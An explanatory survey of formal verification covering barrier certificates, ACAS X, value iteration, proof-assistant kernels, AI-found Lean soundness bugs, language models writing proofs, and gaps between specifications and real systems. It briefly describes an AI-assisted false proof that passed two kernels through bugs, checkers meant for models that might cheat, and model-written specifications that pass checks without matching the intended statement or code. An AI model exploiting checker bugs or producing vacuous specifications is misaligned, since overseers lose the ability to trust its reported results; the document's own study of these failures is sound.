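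The thermostat violates the second condition, because the temperature doesn't jump when the heater switches. We could still analyse it by hand, but the general problem is undecidable without that condition. Henzinger and colleagues showed that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to timed automata makes reachability undecidable. Such automata can simulate a machine with two unbounded counters, whose halting problem is undecidable, by storing each counter's value n in a real-valued variable, for example as 1/2ⁿ.

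### Reachability over bounded time

Tools can get around this by over-approximating the states the system can reach within a fixed time. For the thermostat, starting at 20 degrees with the heater on, the possible temperatures at the first three readings are [20.2, 20.4], [20.4, 20.8] and [20.6, 21.2]. At the third reading, the heater switches off if the temperature is above 21 and stays on otherwise, so the tool has to follow both cases. The number of cases can grow quickly. Merging them limits the number but adds states the system can't reach. For more complicated equations, tools enclose the possible states in zonotopes or Taylor models.

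The proof holds only up to the chosen time limit, unless all the states from some point on fall inside sets the tool has already explored. In that case, the explored sets form an invariant.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety for all time without computing which states the system reaches. It is a function B of the state that is at most 0 on every initial state, is positive on every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. B therefore can't become positive, so the system can't reach an unsafe state.

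Take the equation dx/dt = −x, with initial states |x| ≤ 1 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 2. The function B = x² − 2 meets the conditions:

- On unsafe states, x² is at least 4, so B is at least 2.
- On initial states, x² is at most 1, so B is at most −1.
- By the chain rule, dB/dt = 2x × dx/dt = −2x², which is never positive.

The states with B ≤ 0, those with |x| ≤ √2, form a continuous-time inductive invariant. For a hybrid automaton, each location has its own function, and switching between locations must not make the value positive.

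*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, by Prajna and Jadbabaie, also proposes a weaker third condition, which requires dB/dt ≤ 0 only where B = 0. This version is unsound as stated. Let dx/dt = 1, with initial states x ≤ −1 and unsafe states x ≥ 1, and take B = x³. Then dB/dt = 3x², which is 0 where B = 0, so all the conditions hold, yet x moves from −1 to 1 in two seconds. Requiring dB/dt < 0 where B = 0 repairs the rule.

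For systems described by polynomials, a computer can search for B. It starts with a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and a semidefinite solver looks for values that make the expression in each condition a sum of squares, which can't be negative. In the example, −dB/dt is 2x², which is already a square. For polynomials of fixed degree, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. If the search fails, the system may still be safe. The solver makes rounding errors, so *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) recommends checking the result symbolically.

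### Differential dynamic logic and ACAS X

The computer scientist André Platzer extended program logic to continuous motion. In his differential dynamic logic, the formula p → [α]q means that if p holds at the start, then q holds after every run of α, like the Hoare triple {p} α {q}. The program α can contain assignments, choices, loops and differential equations. The barrier example becomes

|x| ≤ 1 → [x′ = −x] |x| < 2

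where x′ is the rate of change of x. An equation can run for any length of time, so the formula covers every moment. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can prove it with the invariant x² ≤ 2, by the same calculation as before.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) applied the logic to ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to prevent mid-air collisions. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It looks up its advice in a table with scores for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. The table was far too large to verify directly.

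The team instead calculated, for each piece of advice, where the other aircraft can be without coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. The slowest permitted response is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that speed, and then hold it. Every other permitted path lies above this one, so if the other aircraft always stays more than 100 feet below the slowest path while the two are horizontally close, they cannot come within those distances. The team proved these safe regions correct in KeYmaera X, with the speeds, delays and accelerations as symbols rather than fixed numbers, so the proofs also apply to later versions of the table.

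They then compared the regions with the table's advice, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet a minute towards another that is 600 feet higher and descending. If both continue, they pass safely. The table advises "do not climb", and following that advice without a later correction leads to a conflict. ACAS X can often correct its advice, so the team also looked for states where the table's first advice left no later advice that was certain to prevent a conflict, even though different first advice would have left at least one. They found between 32 million and 899 million such states, depending on the delay and acceleration assumed for the pilot. Not all of them are dangerous, because the proved regions leave out some safe positions.

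Jeannin and colleagues call this comparison a test of the table rather than a verification, because they didn't check the values that ACAS X interpolates between the stored states. The proofs about the regions are complete, but they assume that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) points out that such severe restrictions limit what earlier analyses guarantee in real encounters.

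Every proof about a hybrid system depends on the equations in this way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm's requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but experiments on the physical hardware revealed gaps.

### Markov chains and decision processes

The scores in the ACAS X table come from a model with probabilities. The simplest such model is a Markov chain, a transition system in which each state has fixed probabilities for its next state, regardless of what happened before. Suppose a device sends a message. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, fails permanently with probability 1/4, and otherwise leads to another attempt. If p is the probability of eventual success, then

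p = 1/2 + p/4

because after a retry the device is back where it started. The solution is p = 2/3. A larger chain has one such linear equation for each state.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices that a controller makes or that have unknown probabilities. Suppose the device can also use a second channel, on which an attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, fails permanently with probability 1/4 and leads to a retry with probability 1/2. A scheduler, also called a policy, chooses the channel for each attempt. If it always chooses the second channel, the probability of success p satisfies p = 1/4 + p/2, so p = 1/2. This is the minimum over all schedulers. The maximum is 2/3, and schedulers that switch channels fall in between. For the probability of reaching a state, some scheduler that always makes the same choice in the same state achieves the maximum, and another such scheduler achieves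 the minimum.

The logic PCTL replaces CTL's "on every run" and "on some run" with bounds on probability. For example, P≥0.6 [F success] means that the probability of eventual success is at least 0.6. This formula is true of the first channel on its own. In an MDP, the bound normally has to hold for every scheduler. The formula is therefore false when the scheduler can choose, because the minimum probability of success is 1/2.

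### Value iteration that stops too early

Model checkers usually solve these equations by value iteration. For the first channel, the method starts with p = 0 and repeatedly replaces p with 1/2 + p/4, which gives 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and so on. The kth value is the probability of success within k attempts. In an MDP, each round uses the best or worst choice in every state. Iteration usually stops when the values change by less than some tolerance.

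But a small change between rounds doesn't mean the answer is close. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0000005, fails permanently with the same probability, and otherwise leads to a retry. The true probability of eventual success is 1/2. With a tolerance of one in a million, value iteration stops after the first round and returns 0.0000005.

Established tools have made this mistake. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a five-state MDP with a true answer of 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both returned 0.7248. Discounting, which is common in planning problems, avoids this difficulty. It multiplies future rewards by a factor γ below 1, so each round shrinks the error by at least that factor. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that stopping when the change is at most ε(1 − γ) guarantees an error of at most ε. Without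 discounting, γ is 1, so this threshold is zero and the rule is useless.

Interval iteration fixes the method by adding a second sequence that approaches the answer from above. For the first channel, starting from p = 1 gives 0.75, 0.6875, 0.672 and so on. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the checker can stop when they are close enough and return the midpoint. With interval iteration, PRISM and Storm gave correct answers on the five-state example after about 300,000 rounds.

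The upper sequence can get stuck if a scheduler can postpone the outcome forever. If the device may also wait, the equation for the maximum becomes p = max(p, 1/2 + p/4), which p = 1 satisfies, so the sequence can stay at 1. To prevent this, the checker first finds each group of states in which a scheduler can remain forever. It merges the group into one state and keeps only the choices that lead out of it.

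Newer methods need fewer iterations. Quatmann and Katoen's method calculates the bounds during the iteration, which made their checker about 20% faster on average. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) computes a candidate upper bound from the result of ordinary value iteration and then tries to verify it, which usually adds only moderate work.

### Statistical model checking and scale

Statistical model checking avoids solving the equations by simulating many random runs and counting how often the property holds. About 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model. The error can still exceed 0.01 in up to one case out of 20, whereas interval iteration guarantees its error bound. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs, and even 1.8 million runs would probably miss a failure that occurs once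 in a billion runs. Simulation also needs a fixed scheduler, so it can't directly find the minimum or maximum probability over all schedulers. *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2019) gives a similar guarantee for hybrid systems, using barrier certificates whose safety claim comes with an error probability and a confidence level.

The main limit on numerical model checking is the number of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's board game in which players collect fruit before a raven arrives. A small version with two kinds of fruit has 90 states, and the full game has about 22,500. Computers can handle far larger models. If each state has four transitions, storing them takes roughly 64 bytes per state, so 8 gigabytes can hold about 100 million states. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative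 Verification* (2024) compared three tools on a machine with the same amount of memory. Storm was the fastest on every benchmark except one, where PET was faster because it explored only a very small part of the model.

All these results depend on the probabilities in the model being right, but in practice they are often estimates. Storm can also analyse interval MDPs, in which each probability lies within a given range. If the first channel's success rate is between 0.45 and 0.55 and its retry rate is still 1/4, the probability of eventual success is between 0.6 and about 0.73.

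## Proof assistants and automated theorem provers

PRISM and Storm both returned a wrong probability for a model with only five states. A mistake anywhere in such a tool can affect its answers. In a proof assistant, only the kernel, which checks every step of a proof, has to be right. People, search programs or language models can therefore find the proof by any method.

The kernel should be small enough for people to examine. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) cites a remark by J Moore, who helped write the prover NQTHM. He said that for a long time NQTHM's code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them than to read the code.

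### Milner's abstract type of theorems

The British computer scientist Robin Milner built a proof checker called LCF at Stanford in 1972. It stored every proof in full, and the proofs soon filled the computer's memory of about one megabyte. For its successor at Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep only the theorems and discard the proof steps. In *From LCF to HOL*, Mike Gordon, who worked on the Edinburgh system, compares this to a lecturer erasing the start of a proof from a small blackboard to make room for the rest.

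If the steps are gone, something else has to guarantee that a theorem really had a proof. Milner's solution was a programming language, ML, in which "theorem" can be an abstract type. Any code may store or print a theorem, but only the kernel's functions can create one, and these functions are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. Two of them might be:

- refl takes a term t and returns the theorem t = t.
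- trans takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns a = c. If the two middle terms differ, it reports an error.

ML's type checker rejects any program that tries to make a theorem without calling the kernel, so every theorem must have come from a series of kernel calls.

Users rarely call these rules directly. They use tactics, which are programs that work backwards from a goal. A tactic for "A and B" splits it into the goals A and B, and returns a function that builds the theorem from proofs of the two parts. If a buggy tactic omits the goal B, the user can prove A and appear to be finished. But the function then has to call the kernel's rule for "and", and it fails because that rule needs a theorem for each part. The bug wastes the user's time but doesn't produce a false theorem, so anyone can add tactics to such a system without adding to the trusted base.

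### Proofs that other programs can recheck

The main alternative keeps the complete proof, as a proof term, so that an independent program can check it later. This is known as the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, and the proof assistants Rocq and Lean meet it. Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that someone who distrusts the proof assistant can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. Milner's design needs far less memory, but it keeps no proof term, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel.

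Tactics are outside the trusted base in Lean too. Until August 2026, Lean's grind tactic could treat two ways of writing the same machine number as different values. In one case, this led to a proof that the kernel rejected, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

### Higher-order logic

A kernel also needs a logic, and most proof assistants use one of two kinds. The older is simple type theory, which the logician Alonzo Church published in 1940. Every term has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from natural numbers to truth values". Statements can refer to all functions or all predicates as well as to all numbers, so the logic is called higher-order. Gordon chose this logic in the 1980s to verify hardware, because a signal in a circuit is a function from time to values, and a statement about a device has to cover every possible signal. Descendants of his system, HOL, include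 HOL4 and HOL Light. Isabelle/HOL uses nearly the same logic.

The counting program adds 2 to y on each pass, so we can define its result after n passes as a recursive function and prove that it equals 2n. In Isabelle/HOL:

```
fun count :: "nat ⇒ nat" where
  "count 0 = 0"
| "count (Suc n) = count n + 2"

theorem count_double: "count n = 2 * n"
  by (induct n) auto
```

"Suc n" means n + 1. The tactic induct splits the theorem into a case for 0 and a step from n to n + 1, and auto proves both by simplification. The theorem is a formula, and the last line is a set of instructions for finding its proof. Once Isabelle has run them, it can discard the individual proof steps.

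### Propositions as types

Rocq and Lean use dependent type theory, in which a type can mention a value. A proposition is then a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. In Lean, the same theorem can be written like this:

```
def count : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => count n + 2

theorem count_double : ∀ n, count n = 2 * n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg (fun y : Nat => y + 2) (count_double n)
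```

Here count_double is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that count n = 2 * n, so the type of its result depends on n. For 0, both sides compute to 0, so the function returns rfl, the proof that a thing equals itself. For n + 1, the function calls itself to get a proof that count n = 2 * n, and congrArg adds 2 to both sides. The left side is then count (n + 1) by definition, and the right side is 2 * (n + 1). The recursive call supplies the induction hypothesis. To check the proof, the kernel only has to check that the program has the right type. Lean users normally write tactics, as Isabelle users do, and Lean turns them into a program of this kind.

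These programs must terminate, because a function that "proved" a statement for n by calling itself with the same n would have the right type even if the statement were false. Rocq's kernel therefore includes a guard checker, about a thousand lines of code, which checks that each recursive call receives a smaller argument. Lean translates recursive functions into a more basic form of recursion before they reach the kernel.

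### Expressiveness, automation and kernel size

Dependent types can express some things more directly than higher-order logic. In Lean, the lists with exactly n elements form a type, and joining a list of length m to one of length n gives a list in the type for length m + n. In higher-order logic, a type can't depend on the variable n, so the length usually becomes a separate condition in the theorem. But dependent types also cause difficulties that higher-order logic avoids. Lean's kernel treats the types for m + n and n + m as different because it can't show that they are equal by computation alone, so the user has to convert lists from one to the other.

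Lean's logic is also much stronger than higher-order logic, which is far weaker than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's logic proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large for ZFC to prove that they exist.

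This weakness hardly mattered when Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, and his group at Cambridge formalised advanced mathematics, though he had expected it to. In *Why don't you use dependent types?* (2025), he reports that the group formalised Grothendieck schemes, a central notion of modern algebraic geometry, and gave the first proof in any proof assistant that every field has an algebraically closed extension. He could recall only a couple of theorems that required adding the axioms of set theory, and those mentioned set-theoretic objects in their statements. He also credits Lean's community with formalising a vast amount of mathematics very quickly. The size of the libraries and the number of people working on them seem to have mattered more than the choice of logic.

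Simple types make automation easier, because formulas in higher-order logic are closer to what automatic provers accept. They also allow a very small kernel. The HOL Light kernel has about 400 lines of code, with ten inference rules and three axioms, while the kernels of Lean and Rocq have thousands of lines. Much of the difference comes from recursion and recursive data types. In Isabelle/HOL, the command "fun" constructs the function from simpler definitions and proves the two equations for count as theorems, so a bug in "fun" can't make the logic inconsistent.

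### The kernel bugs of 2026

A soundness bug in a kernel lets someone prove "false", and from "false" every other statement follows. Proof assistants have had such bugs before. For example, Rocq 9.1, from September 2025, fixed errors in the guard checker that led to inconsistencies (Rocq, release page, 2025). But AI has made these bugs much easier to find, and in July 2026 Lean had two such bugs within a week.

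Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), it posed no great danger, because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people or models that might cheat.

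On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. The conjecture says that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, we always reach 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of "false" and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026).

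The kernel was missing a check on certain recursive data types. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of the system rejects the faulty input, so the bug gives little reason to doubt proofs by honest users.

More worryingly, the false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did make the missing check, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developer had just fixed. The proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

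### Small kernels or several kernels

Paulson drew two conclusions from the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). First, stored proofs use a great deal of memory for very little benefit. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and nanoda had failed as well. Second, the bug was in a feature that doesn't need to be in a kernel. Systems based on higher-order logic derive recursive types and functions from a few axioms. These derivations take a lot of work, but mistakes in them can't lead to contradictions. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommended HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, offers still more assurance.

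The second argument is strong, but a small kernel can still be wrong if one of its rules is wrong. Gordon recalls that the first rules for making definitions in HOL seemed obviously correct, until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that a definition could introduce a contradiction. The abstract type of theorems did not prevent this, because it guarantees only that every theorem follows from the rules.

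A partial counterexample to Paulson's first argument came two days after his post, when de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI model specialised in security and found several more mistakes. Nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them, though they came from a deliberate search and not from proofs that anyone had relied on. Lean's August release notes list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could let an invalid proof pass comparator unless the user also ran an external checker.

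De Moura argues that getting an invalid proof past both checkers took two separate bugs, so independent checking works as long as users keep every checker up to date. But the copied bug in lean4lean shows that extra kernels help only to the extent that their bugs are independent. Stored proofs also allow the kernel to run in a separate process, where a malicious tactic can't tamper with its memory.

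### A kernel with a consistency proof

Lean's developers then added more kernels and proved some of them correct. As de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the October release includes a command that rechecks a project with all of them:

| Kernel | Language | What has a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | nothing |
| nanoda | Rust | nothing |
| lean4lean | Lean | part of its correctness, with the rest expected within months |
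| con-leche | Lean | consistency |
| con-ron | Rust | agreement with con-leche's algorithm |

Claude models wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which they are all true. "False" has no such interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

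The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the proof, so any mistake in the proof would have had to get past that kernel. The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a running program could also contain bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false theorem would now probably be accepted only if each of the two compilers or runtimes had a separate error.

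On Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library with 2.5 million lines, the verified kernel con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But Paulson's complaint about memory is becoming more relevant as AI writes longer proofs. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and another Lean project has over 50 million. De Moura concedes that the present way of running external kernels does not scale to such sizes. Even the ordinary check can be hard to repeat. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes running out of memory on the Fermat proof, then succeeding on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes lent by Anthropic.

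### Resolution and superposition

A kernel only checks proofs, so a person or another program has to find them. Since the 1960s, automatic provers have done this for statements in first-order logic, where "for all" and "there exists" range over objects but not over functions or sets. Vampire and E, two of the best known, work by refutation. They add the negation of the claim to the known facts, turn everything into clauses, and try to derive the empty clause, which is a contradiction.

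SAT solvers use resolution on clauses without variables. In 1965, John Alan Robinson extended resolution to statements about all objects by combining it with unification, which finds values for variables that make two expressions identical. For example, P(x, f(a)) and P(b, f(y)) become identical when x = b and y = a. But x and f(x) cannot be unified, because no finite expression contains itself. If several substitutions work, the algorithm returns the most general one, which restricts the variables no more than necessary.

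Given the clauses "x is not even, or x + 2 is even" and "0 is even", resolution unifies x with 0 and derives "0 + 2 is even". It can then derive "0 + 2 + 2 is even" from that, and so on without end, so a prover has to choose its steps carefully.

Equality needs special treatment, because it lets us replace any expression with an equal one at any place in a formula. Superposition, which Leo Bachmair and Harald Ganzinger developed around 1990, combines unification with replacement. Suppose an operation has a left identity e and a right identity r, and we want to prove that they are equal. The prover starts with three clauses:

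1. e · x = x
2. y · r = y
3. e ≠ r (the negated claim)

It unifies the left sides of the first two by setting x = r and y = e, which turns both into e · r. The first clause now gives e · r = r and the second gives e · r = e, so the prover derives

4. r = e

Replacing e with r in the third clause gives r ≠ r, which is impossible. That leaves the empty clause, so the claim is true.

Superposition limits the number of such steps by ordering expressions and never replacing a smaller one with a larger one. The prover also discards clauses that follow from simpler ones. The method is still complete, meaning that if the clauses contradict each other, a search that postpones no step forever will eventually find the contradiction. If they don't, the search may never end. Every prover for first-order logic has this limitation because no algorithm can decide that logic in general.

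In practice, success depends largely on which clause the prover works on next. Vampire runs through a schedule of strategies, each for a short time, because one strategy may fail for an hour on a theorem that another proves in less than a second. These provers are weak at induction. For the theorem about count, a person or a tactic would normally choose the induction first, and the prover would then easily prove the two remaining goals.

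### Hammers

A hammer connects a proof assistant to these provers. The first widely used one was Sledgehammer, which Paulson and colleagues in Cambridge and Munich developed for Isabelle. It works in three stages:

1. Select facts. Isabelle's libraries contain many thousands of theorems, far too many for a prover to search. Sledgehammer picks up to about a thousand that look relevant, for example because they share symbols with the goal or because similar proofs used them.
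2. Call provers. It translates the goal and the facts into first-order logic, or another language the provers accept, and runs several of them at once, including Vampire, E and SMT solvers.
3. Rebuild the proof. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer notes which facts it used. There are usually only a few. An Isabelle tactic such as metis, which is a small resolution prover, then finds a new proof from just those facts, with every step going through the kernel.

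The user gets one line to insert into the proof. Neither the external provers nor the translation has to be correct, because the third stage rebuilds the proof. If either is wrong, the tactic fails to rebuild it and the user loses a few seconds. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel mention in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that Isabelle can also search for counterexamples, which saves users from trying to prove something false.

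Hammers prove roughly a third to two thirds of library theorems without human help. In 2023, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues reported proving about 60% of the theorems in Mizar, one of the oldest libraries of formal mathematics, with E, Vampire and machine learning. They proved 75% when they gave the provers only the facts used in the human proof, so choosing the facts is a large part of the difficulty. In the same year, Mikuła and colleagues found that Sledgehammer proved 38.3% of a set of Isabelle theorems. Their own tool, Magnushammer, selected facts with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and passed them directly to Isabelle's tactics. It proved 59.5% of the set, and 71% when combined with a language model that wrote the other proof steps.

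### Language models as proof writers

Language models have since taken over much more of the work. A model can choose an induction, invent a helpful lemma or plan an argument many pages long, none of which a first-order prover does well. It leaves the routine steps to hammers and tactics like grind, and reads the error messages when a proof fails. The system Aleph now proves 99.4% of the problems in PutnamBench, which are formal versions of questions from a difficult mathematics competition for university students. The Claude agent that re-proved the 4,257 lemmas of Iris is another example.

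In September, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that people no longer have to write Lean code themselves and that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir". The company Axiom has since announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof spans thousands of pages of journal articles.

The same methods work on large programs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to approve the result. By November they had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work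 also led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but ordinary code can trigger about 55 that crash Python or corrupt its memory. The kernel checks the proofs about the Lean versions, but only the tests and the second agent's review support the claim that these versions behave like the original C code.

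## What a formal guarantee covers and what it assumes

Every formal guarantee has a gap like the one between CPython's C code and its Lean version. A proof is about a mathematical model, and it shows that if its assumptions hold, every behaviour of the model meets the specification. No proof can show that the model matches the physical system or that the specification expresses what users want, because neither the system nor the users' wishes are mathematical objects.

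The word "verified" is therefore not very informative on its own. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop talking about "formally verified software" and to name the properties they proved and the thing they proved them about. Five questions usually bring out what a claim amounts to:

- Which property does the proof establish?
- Is it about a design, source code or a compiled program?
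- Which inputs does it cover?
- What does it assume?
- What checked it?

The proof for the Dafny version of the counting program shows that the program terminates with y = 2n for every n ≥ 0. Dafny checked the proof with an SMT solver. The proof is about the Dafny source code and assumes that integers can be arbitrarily large and that the compiler is correct. The wrong result on 8-bit numbers doesn't contradict the proof, because the 8-bit version is a different program.

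### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with automatically generated inputs. Each has small test programs, or entry points, that take a block of bytes and pass it to some of the library's functions. The proofs cover 239 of these entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms:

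| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Property | the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| Object | a compiled, single-threaded program for RISC-V processors, with all its library code included |
| Inputs | every input under 64 MB |
| Assumptions | the models of the processor and of Linux are accurate, and the program has a fixed memory budget |
| Checker | the Rocq kernel |

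The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not establish this. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Because the proofs are about compiled code, a compiler bug can't invalidate them. Keles sees this as a real improvement but points out that the models of the processor and of Linux still need checking.

The property is narrow, however. An image decoder that always returned the wrong picture could satisfy it. The theorem doesn't cover functions that the entry point never calls, or programs with several threads. Most people also run these libraries on other processors, where the compiled code is different. When Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies only to the corrected version. Anthropic is publishing the trusted components that were not yet public, along with specifications for the entry points that Claude couldn't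 prove, and has invited others to check the work.

A richer property needs a longer specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. These properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which nobody needs to read. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor's instructions behave, and a mistake there could make the theorem meaningless.

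### Proving the wrong statement

Readers can easily assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October, OpenAI released mathematics papers that included 290 results with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily have thought it did.

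Even a statement that looks right may be wrong. The same post gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n ≥ 3. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would quickly find this mistake.

Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example in *The proof is in the spec*, where a language model had to formalise the incorrect step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean would accept a proof of it. They also cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Their company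 sells verification services, so it has an interest in stressing the need for expert specifications, but these figures come from other researchers.

Language models make similar mistakes when they model programs. Researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol, and it returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading language models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

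Sometimes nobody has read the whole statement of a theorem. Axiom's theorem on the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the mathematician who wrote the Xena post had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence because if the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the real group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad could add extra groups to the list and leave the theorem provable.

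### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

Running systems have more places where a proof can lose touch with reality. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months reading and testing the code of three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof. The team found 16 bugs:

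| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the network or the operating system. Chapar's algorithms need a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before the new one was on disk, so a crash in between could lose data. A client could also hide extra commands inside a single request, because Verdi's code for packing requests did not escape line breaks in the client's data.

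One crash happened inside code that Coq had generated from a verified function. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

To test IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch off its protection against duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification, although it could carry out the same request twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not include the protection. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug because applications usually rely on such protection. Deliberately breaking a program takes little effort and can reveal what its specification leaves out.

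Two of the three tool bugs could make the tool accept incorrect programs. The team built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that verification worked where the developers applied it, since mature unverified systems have many such bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim-layer bugs. But three prototypes are a small sample, and the team focused on the systems' own code and specifications, so it may have missed problems elsewhere in the trusted base.

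### Random programs for CompCert

A larger test of a verified program gave a similar result. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) presented Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This comparison works only for programs with a single correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer.

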